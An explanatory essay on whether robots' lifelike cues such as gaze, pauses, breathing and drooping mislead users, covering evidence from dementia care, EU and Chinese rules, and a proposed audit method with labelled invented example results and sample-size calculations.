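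The cardboard robot's main attractions are price and privacy. Robots commonly used in research on gaze cost more than $30,000, and a robot with a camera could record a child even if its maker promises that it won't. The cardboard robot has no camera or microphone. In one proposed use, it plays a recorded story through a speaker, and a parent or teacher pauses the story when the child's attention drifts. Kadem writes that the robot then "appears to watch and wait", although it is the adult who notices and responds to the child.

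This robot's gaze would pass only one of Danaher's tests. It seems to follow people around the room, but the robot cannot describe anyone or react to what they do. Ethical behaviourism therefore gives no reason to treat the robot as able to see, and by the rule its eyes are misleading.

How much a misleading gaze matters depends on what people do as a result. A robot that looks away while filming people invades their privacy. One that looks at people without seeing them does not, but it could give a child false reassurance, for instance that it would notice if the child fell and got hurt. An adult can easily explain that the robot's eyes can't see. The illusion would probably persist, since it arises in perception, but the child would know not to rely on it.

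### Pauses and breaths

In the Mirror Eyes experiment, bands appeared and disappeared around the robot's irises while it processed a request, much like a loading icon. People who saw the bands could correctly conclude that the robot was still working.

A delay can also create a false impression, since people in Tan and colleagues' experiment rated slower answers as more thoughtful. A company that delayed a robot's advice to make it seem more considered would be misleading people about how the robot arrived at it.

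A robot may also pause for reasons other than computation. It might already have its answer but wait for a slow speaker to finish, or hesitate before a risky movement so that someone can stop it. These pauses still reflect what the robot is doing, but it needs another cue, such as a light that shows it is listening, to show why it has paused.

Breathing is a harder case because robots don't need to breathe. In *Invisible Strings*, Lewis, Collins and colleagues (2026) drew up eight design principles from books on puppetry and discussions with professional puppeteers, including "If the Robot is Alive, it is Breathing". They suggest that a slight, regular rise and fall can make a robot seem alive, that quick, shaky breaths can make it seem anxious, and that an intake of breath before it lifts a box can warn people that it is about to move.

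The warning breath reflects a real state of the robot if the robot makes it only when it is about to act. Lewis and colleagues know of no research on whether such a breath helps people coordinate with robots. Anxious breathing would also reflect a real state if it signalled, say, the robot's uncertainty about its grip, but people might still conclude that the robot was afraid. The regular rise and fall shows at most that the robot is switched on, and a small light could show that without suggesting life.

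### Users who may not be able to discount a cue

Many adults can enjoy a breathing robot without believing it is alive, but this may be harder for people with dementia. Wang and colleagues reviewed 26 studies in which a total of 558 people with dementia spent time with robots such as Paro, a furry seal, and robotic cats and dogs. Some of the robots blinked or had a simulated heartbeat. In one study, researchers programmed a humanoid to sway slightly when it wasn't talking, so that it seemed to breathe.

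People often responded to the robots as living things. When a robot baby called Hiro cried, one woman repeatedly touched its crotch and tried to undress it, apparently to check its diaper. Someone else thought it was hungry and said, "I can't breastfeed him." Some people took a robotic cat's meowing as a request and became distressed because they could not meet it. By the standards of emotional alignment, this is overshooting that harms the person.

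Some people knew that a robotic animal was not real, including one who remarked that a robotic cat had two broken legs and added, "Good job it's not real!" Care staff in one study said most residents knew a robotic pet was not a real animal but often came to believe it was when it moved. In another study, one participant saw a robotic cat as a machine on some days and as a real cat on others, partly because of its purring and breathing. So telling someone once that a robot is a machine may not be enough.

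The people around the robot also influenced how participants saw it. Thirteen studies reported how staff, relatives or researchers talked about the robot during sessions. In five of these studies, they encouraged the illusion that it was alive, for example by saying that Paro liked someone. No study reported explaining the robot's nature to participants afterwards.

Wang and colleagues distinguish between people who willingly play along with a robot and people who form a false belief that slower reflection never corrects. They think deception becomes a problem in the second case, though the benefits might sometimes justify it. Many of the studies described participants as calmer or happier, but only nine measured benefits quantitatively, and several of those found no statistically reliable improvement.

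The review cannot establish which cues cause false beliefs, because the robots combined many cues and the studies did not isolate them. Most of the evidence also comes from researchers and caregivers, who may have mistaken play for belief. Wang and colleagues suggest keeping some machine-like features to remind people what the robot is. That seems a sensible precaution, but it may not work, since one person took a robotic cat's hard body as a sign that it was injured.

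### Would plainer robots be less safe?

Engineers have a practical reason to keep lifelike cues. If a robot never looks at an object before grasping it, or never visibly prepares to move, people nearby may not know what it will do next and could be hurt by a heavy arm.

This is a good argument against removing every cue, and it is consistent with the rule, which is to keep the cues that carry information and make them more reliable. In the Mirror Eyes experiment, the reflections helped people stop a mistaken robot sooner because they showed the robot's actual target. Eyes that moved around the room just to make the robot look lively would have made it harder to predict.

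Designers can also use cues that don't resemble anything alive, such as arrows or lights. These might avoid some false impressions, but people may take longer to learn them. The Mirror Eyes experiment can't show whether eyes are worth the risk, because the robot had eyes in both conditions. A useful comparison would show the same picture of the target on a plain screen.

The philosophers Luisa Damiano and Paul Dumouchel defend humanlike cues on similar grounds. According to Danaher, they think such cues help people and robots coordinate, and that people can respond to them without any false belief. When a robot turns its eyes towards a shelf, a worker can move out of the way without supposing that the robot wants anything. But the eyes help only if they are connected to the software that chooses where the arm goes. If a separate program animates them to look natural, the worker may move the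 wrong way.

### What the rule leaves open

A cue can track a real state and still mislead people. If a robot's chest rises and falls whenever its power is on, people may take the movement as a sign of life. The Mirror Eyes robot displayed a smile after it completed a task, which accurately signalled success, but someone could easily have thought it was pleased. The rule should therefore also require that people take the cue to mean roughly what it tracks. Designers can check this only by asking the robot's users, because an engineer, a toddler and a person with dementia may interpret the same smile differently.

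Even with this condition, the rule works best for states that engineers can inspect, such as which object a robot has selected or whether it is still processing a request. It cannot determine which feelings a robot should express, because nobody knows how to check whether the robot has them.

If a robot winces whenever a sensor detects damage to its arm, most people will take the wince as a sign of pain. A warning light would be more honest if the robot feels nothing, but if it does feel pain, the light would hide its suffering and lead people to underestimate what it feels.

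Schwitzgebel and Sebo allow designers to correct for people's known biases. If people tend to see too much feeling in robots with faces, designers can make the faces less expressive so that people's reactions end up about right. It is harder to justify deliberately making people's reactions less accurate on the grounds that a mistake in one direction would do more harm than a mistake in the other. Schwitzgebel and Sebo note that this is arguably a kind of deception, and they leave open whether it is acceptable.

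For a robot that can talk, they offer a partial solution, which is to train its language model to express uncertainty about its moral status and explain why. A robot with a damaged arm could then report the damage and, if someone asked whether it hurt, say that experts disagree about whether machines like it can feel anything. That would suit an adult who thought to ask, but a three-year-old who had just seen the robot wince would probably have already decided that it was in pain.

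## How to audit a robot's effect on its users

Designers have to test a robot with people to find out how a care-home resident will understand its gaze or breathing, because they can't tell from its software. As of December 2026, neither the European Union's rules on AI manipulation and disclosure nor China's rules on humanlike AI services require anyone to test how a robot's movement, gaze or timing affects its users.

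### What laws and standards ask

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, reprinted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably weakens people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

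A robot's behaviour could fall under this ban. The European Commission's examples of subliminal techniques include misdirection and "temporal manipulation", according to Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban can also protect people who know about a technique but cannot resist it. Most lifelike cues do no significant harm, so a likelier target is the imaginary pet robot that droops until its owner buys an upgrade with the money for his daughter's dentist. To prove a breach, someone would have to show that he would not have bought the upgrade without the drooping. Comparing owners of drooping and non-drooping robots would be a good way to test this, but Article 5 does not prescribe a method.

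Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has also required providers to make sure people know when they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply this duty to humanoid robots and robotic companion pets. One stated purpose is to help people calibrate their trust. A robot is more obviously artificial when its mechanical parts are visible and less so when it closely resembles a living thing, so a robotic pet that looks and behaves much like a real one needs a notice. Periodic reminders are likely to be necessary when a system interacts with children or elderly people, or when users may become emotionally attached to it.

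So the robot's appearance and behaviour help determine whether it needs a notice, but providers don't have to measure what people believe after reading one. A notice that a robot is an AI also doesn't show how well it works, and everyone who followed the faulty evacuation robot could already see that it was a robot.

The EU postponed some other parts of the Act in 2026. Rules for high-risk AI built into products such as toys will apply from 2 August 2028, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*. The EU did not postpone the duty to disclose interactive AI, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator.

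China's rules, in force since 15 July 2026, deal more directly with emotional attachment. They cover services that imitate a person's personality, thinking and communication style to provide continuing emotional interaction, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). The rules would probably cover a talking companion robot, but they would not cover a work assistant that offers no such interaction. Providers must not foster emotional dependence or use emotional manipulation to push users into unreasonable decisions that harm them. They must tell users that they are dealing with an AI and, after every two hours of continuous use, remind them how long they have been using it. They may not offer minors virtual partners or family members.

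Providers must also assess a service's safety before launch, after new technology significantly changes it, and when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The full text, which the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa translated as *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), requires the assessment to cover items including users' ages, how long they use the service, how the provider responds to crises, and protections for minors and elderly people, but not movement, gaze or timing. China's industry ministry has separately issued a standards system for humanoid robots, which the lawyers 段, 王 and colleagues describe in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (2026) as a response to questions of physical safety and responsibility.

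Two voluntary standards are closer to the subject. IEEE 7014, from the engineering association IEEE, covers the ethics of "emulated empathy", in which a system detects or simulates emotional states. A manufacturer has to follow it only if a contract or a regulator requires it. The British standard BS 8611 helps designers identify ethical hazards in robots, including deception. It is a guide, so it can recommend a test but not require one.

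### Listing the cues

The audit described here is a proposal, not an established procedure. It combines methods from the experiments on gaze, trust and moral concern.

To audit a care-home robot that fetches boxes of supplies from open shelves, for example, auditors would first list every cue that might suggest a mind and ask the engineers what triggers each one in the software.

| Cue | What triggers it | What users may conclude | Version for comparison |
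|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes turn to a box | The software has selected that box | It has seen the box | Eyes stay still |
| Eyes wander while it drives | A timer | It is watching out for people | Eyes face forward |
| Pause before answering | The speech software is still working | It is thinking | Same pause, with a progress light |
| Head droops after a mistake | An error code | It is sad or sorry | Error light only |

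The auditors should check the engineers' answers against the robot's logs. If the robot's eyes are supposed to turn to the selected box but do so on only 70 per cent of trials, the cue is less informative than it appears in the table. Before the main test, the auditors should also ask a few users what they think each cue means, because users may draw conclusions that no engineer thought of.

### Changing the cue but not the competence

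Next, the auditors make versions of the robot that differ in one cue. All versions should have the same body, because more humanlike robots elicit more empathy and moral concern, as *Whether We Care, How We Reason* (2026) notes in reviewing earlier research. The versions should also take the same time, make the same mistakes and come with the same description.

A robot's competence can easily change by accident. When Schulz and colleagues gave the robot Fetch a gentler speed profile, it got stuck four times as often. Auditors can avoid this by scripting the outcomes, so that every participant sees the same successes and failures in the same order.

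Switching off an informative cue removes useful information as well as movement. If the robot looks at the box it is about to take, people who can see its eyes have a good reason to rely on it differently. The auditors therefore need a third version, whose eyes move just as much but replay movements from another session. The infant studies used the same kind of control to separate the effect of responsiveness from that of movement alone. Comparing the replayed eyes with still eyes shows the effect of movement, and comparing them with the working eyes shows what the information adds.

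The European Commission notes that the EU AI Act's exemption for testing before release does not cover tests in real-world conditions. A robot on trial in a working care home would therefore normally have to identify itself as an AI. If every version of the robot carries the same notice, the auditors can measure the effects that remain after people have read it.

### Measuring beliefs, reliance and sacrifice

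Participants should rate the robot's agency and experience on separate scales, because a cue may affect one without the other. Reaction times or eye movements can show whether people noticed a cue, but they cannot replace these ratings.

To measure reliance, the auditors can have care workers watch the robot fetch a box and then choose whether to use it straight away or spend a minute checking the label. They should analyse correct and wrong deliveries separately. The invented results below are for 100 deliveries, 80 correct and 20 wrong.

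| Robot's eyes | Correct boxes used unchecked | Wrong boxes used unchecked | Unnecessary checks | Mistakes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still | 75% | 70% | 20 | 14 |
| Turn to the selected box | 90% | 30% | 8 | 6 |
| Replay unrelated movements | 90% | 85% | 8 | 17 |

Both kinds of moving eyes make workers more willing to use a correct box. Auditors who tested only correct deliveries would rate the two kinds equally good, although workers with the replayed eyes miss nearly three times as many mistakes as workers with the other kind.

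The audit should also measure moral concern with a choice that costs participants money. Suppose each participant earns a £10 bonus and learns that engineers will soon strike the robot's arm repeatedly to test its strength. The participant can give up some of the bonus to have the engineers simulate the test on a computer instead. The offer should be real, so that the audit doesn't deceive participants. Another group gets the same offer for an equally expensive printer. If they pay just as much to spare the printer, people are probably trying to avoid waste rather than protect the robot for its own sake.

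Half of the participants should make this choice before rating the robot's mind, because asking someone whether a robot feels pain may give them the idea that it does.

### Weeks later, and with other users

The auditors should repeat the measurements after several weeks of ordinary use. In Abubshait and Wykowska's small study, the rise in attributed intention had almost disappeared by the end of the longest session, and a home robot would repeat its movements far more often. Reliance may also change as people see the robot make mistakes. Attachment could grow over those weeks, and a half-hour session can't show that.

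The test should include all the kinds of people likely to meet the robot, not just its buyers. The European Commission takes a similar approach when judging whether it is obvious that people are dealing with an AI. It expects less knowledge and caution from the average member of an audience that includes children, elderly people or people with disabilities. In the care home, staff may understand what the drooping head means while a resident with dementia tries to comfort the robot.

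The right measure depends on the user. Children can divide tokens between a robot and a person, as they did in a study by Reinecke and colleagues. For people with dementia, trained observers could record whether someone tries to feed the robot, becomes distressed by it or gives up a meal to look after it. The observers should not know which version of the robot they are watching. A guardian's consent may be necessary, but the auditors should also stop if the participant seems unwilling.

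They should report the results for each group separately, because 90 untroubled adults can hide ten frightened children in an average.

### A worked example

Suppose a robot gets 80 per cent of its deliveries right, and its eyes move on a timer, so they carry no information about its work. One group uses this version and another uses a version with still eyes. Both groups have the same practice session, and then the auditors ask each person how many of the next 100 deliveries they expect the robot to get right.

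| | Wandering eyes | Still eyes |
|---|---|---|
| Expected successes | 92% | 83% |
| Actual successes | 80% | 80% |
| Calibration error | 12 points | 3 points |

Both groups expect too much of the robot. The wandering eyes add 9 points to the error (12 − 3), and the other 3 come from something else, such as the robot's appearance or people's general optimism about machines.

Whether a 9-point difference in expected success matters depends on how people act on it. Suppose checking a box takes one minute and always reveals any mistake, while an unnoticed mistake wastes ten minutes. Checking is then worthwhile if the chance of a mistake is above 10 per cent, so someone who expects 83 per cent success will check and someone who expects 92 per cent will not. Over 100 deliveries, checking every box takes 100 minutes, while leaving the 20 mistakes unnoticed wastes 200, so the higher expectation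 doubles the time lost.

Averages can also hide bad calibration. If half of the people with the still-eyed robot expected 66 per cent success and the other half expected 100, their average would still be 83, close to the true rate of 80. But their individual errors would be 14 and 20 points, an average of 17. The auditors should therefore report each person's error as well as the group's average estimate.

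A cue with an effect of the same size can also make people's estimates of a robot more accurate. If the robot succeeded 92 per cent of the time, people who saw the wandering eyes would be right on average, and the others would underestimate its success rate by 9 points. Even then, the manufacturer would do better to show people the robot's record, because the eyes would move the same way if the robot got worse.

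### How many people the test needs

Suppose people's estimates have a standard deviation of 22.5 points. A 9-point difference is then a standardised difference of 0.4. Auditors usually want 80 per cent power, which means that if the true difference is this large, the test will detect it four times out of five. For two separate groups of equal size, the approximate number of people in each is:

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

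Here d is the standardised difference. The figure 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and 0.84 gives 80 per cent power. With d = 0.4, the formula gives 2 × 7.84 / 0.16, or 98 people per group. A small correction for estimating the standard deviation raises this to about 100.

Many of the experiments on robots' movement and gaze had far fewer participants per group. By the same formula, a study with 20 people per group has 80 per cent power only for differences of about 0.9 standard deviations or more. If the auditors want to detect a difference of 0.2 instead of 0.4, they need about 400 people per group.

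Testing the three kinds of eyes would require about 300 people, or somewhat more to allow for several comparisons. If a quarter of participants drop out before the final measurement, the auditors must recruit about 134 per group to finish with 100. Showing that a cue affects children more than adults requires a larger sample. If the effects differ by 0.4 standard deviations, the auditors need about 200 people for each version at each age, or 800 altogether.

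The test can need far fewer people if everyone uses both versions of the robot. If people's scores for the two versions correlate at 0.5, about 50 people in total are enough. But participants may guess what the test is about, and someone who has learned to distrust the first version may also distrust the second.

Few care homes have 200 residents with dementia. Auditors could pool results from several homes, but they should also investigate each serious reaction individually. Even if none of 30 residents has a serious reaction, the true rate could be almost 10 per cent.

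A robot should not pass just because its effect is not statistically significant, since almost any robot would pass a small enough test. Auditors should decide beforehand how large an effect they will tolerate, say 5 points of added expectation, and pass the robot only if the data are precise enough to rule out a larger one. Statistics cannot determine that limit, which should be stricter for a robot that brings medicine than for one that brings towels.

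### Moral concern has no agreed true value

In the worked example, auditors could count the robot's successes and compare them with people's expectations, but they couldn't measure how much moral concern the robot warrants. If people give up an average of £3 to spare the robot a strength test, nobody can show by measurement that the right amount was £0 or £5.

One solution is for the auditors to give philosophers and scientists with different theories of sentience a technical description of the robot, and ask them to rate how much concern it warrants from 0 to 100. The experts should not see the robot in action, since its droop might influence them too. Users would pass if their ratings fell within the experts' range. This test follows the aim of Schwitzgebel and Sebo's Emotional Alignment Design Policy, that people's reactions should fit what a robot is. It could reveal too little concern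 as well as too much.

However, if the experts' range is wide enough, almost any robot will pass. Suppose their answers run from 5 to 40. If users give a robot an average of 12 when it is silent and 35 when it whimpers, both versions pass, even though the whimper has nearly tripled users' concern. The range also depends on whom the auditors invite. Adding one philosopher who thinks any goal-directed system matters morally could raise its upper end to 70.

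Auditors can also test only for shifts caused by cues that carry no evidence of sentience. A whimper that the manufacturer would install whether or not the robot could feel pain should not change anyone's opinion of how to treat the robot. The auditors can therefore object to the rise from 12 to 35 without knowing whether either number is right. They measure the rise by subtraction, as in the calibration example, where the robot's true success rate cancelled out and left 9 points.

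The shift test cannot detect a mistake that all versions share. A sentient robot would pass if every version of it left people indifferent. An empty cue could even move people closer to the right answer by luck. The auditors also have to decide which cues are empty. A whimper is fairly clearly empty if a designer tied it to an error code because it sounded sad to them. But if a robot learned to protect a damaged arm without anyone training it to, that might be some evidence of feeling, and people who disagree about sentience would disagree about whether to count it.

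For most robots now on sale, the shift test is more useful because it needs much less agreement. The experts' range is a worthwhile extra check for large errors, and it matters more if many experts think the robot might be sentient.

### The Moral Concern for Robots Scale

Either test needs a way to measure moral concern. In *Measurement of Moral Concern for Robots*, Nomura, Kanda and Yamada (2019) introduced the Moral Concern for Robots Scale, which measures whether people believe that a robot has moral standing, that people ought to care what happens to it, and that they should protect it. This suits an audit better than a scale of animacy or likeability, because someone can find a robot lively and charming without thinking that it deserves protection. In an online survey of 200 people, scores predicted how helpfully people intended to behave.

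People who say they would help a robot may not give up £3 for one, though. The 2019 paper was also only two pages long. According to the expert checklist in the HRI Scale Database's *Measurement of Moral Concern for Robots (MCRS)* (2024), the paper reported tests of reliability and validity but did not list the final questions, explain how the researchers had removed others, or test the scale's factor structure. Without a test of factor structure, auditors can't be sure that standing, care and protection belong in one score. A cue might make people want to protect a robot without changing their view of its standing, and a single total would not show the difference.

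Yamada and colleagues published a later version of the scale in 2025. Auditors should use that version, after checking that it fills these gaps and that its wording suits the people they are testing. A scale for adults answering online may not be valid for six-year-olds or care-home residents.

The main alternative is Banks and Bowman's Perceived Moral Patiency Scale. Its 18 statements include "This robot should be treated as an equal" and "This robot should be respected". The HRI Scale Database's *Perceived Moral Patiency Scale (PMP)* (2024) reproduces some of them. The statements cover more than concern about harm. Most people would not treat a dog as an equal, but they would still object to someone kicking it. A care worker could also agree that a robot "should be engaged in conversation" just because it takes spoken instructions.

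Neither scale has a correct score for a given robot, so the Moral Concern for Robots Scale is most useful for comparing versions of the same robot, alongside a choice that requires participants to give something up. If adding a whimper raises scores but not how much people will give up, it may have changed only how they talk about the robot. An increase in both is much better evidence that the whimper affects how people would treat the robot.

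### How an audit can go wrong

A manufacturer that knows the audit questions can design the robot to score well on them. For example, it might have the robot announce "I do not feel pain" just before people rate it, but keep the droop that persuades owners to buy upgrades. The robot would then score low for experience while still influencing what people spend. Auditors can make this harder by choosing some of the questions after the design is final, and by giving more weight to what people do than to what they say. They should also be independent of the manufacturer, because it has an interest in the robot passing.

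Short laboratory sessions can make a robot's effect on its users look larger or smaller than it is. A new robot may fascinate people for an hour but bore them within a week, and its mistakes may seem harmless until someone is tired and in a hurry. Laboratory participants also tend to assume that somebody has made the robot safe, as people may have done in Robinette and colleagues' study in a smoky building.

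Videos are cheap and make it easy to show hundreds of people exactly the same behaviour. Ye and Robert's meta-analysis also offers some reassurance about relying on them. But viewers don't have to move out of the robot's way or decide whether to take a box from it. A filmed robot that looks into the camera also seems to look at every viewer, so a video can't properly test whether people notice if the robot is looking at them. Auditors could use videos to find the cues most worth testing, then test those on the physical robot.

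Software updates are perhaps the biggest problem, because they can change a robot after it has passed an audit. An update might shorten its pauses, give it livelier eyes or replace the language model that chooses its words, and users may not adjust their beliefs. When control of a virtual woman switched partway through an interview, Zhang and colleagues found no sign that participants revised their judgement of who was in control. Nobody had told the participants that a switch was possible, and owners of a robot that updates overnight may be in the same position.

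A pass should therefore apply to a particular version of the software. After each update, automatic checks could compare the robot's logs with those from the audit to see whether its response times have changed and whether its eyes still turn to the box it has selected. A large enough change would require a new test with people. China's rules already require a new safety assessment when new technology significantly changes a service, but a manufacturer might not think this applies to livelier eye movements.

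An update can also disrupt calibration without changing any of the robot's cues. If new software raised the care-home robot's success rate from 80 to 95 per cent and people's expectations stayed the same, those who had seen its eyes wander would undertrust it by 3 percentage points, and those who had seen its eyes stay still by 12.
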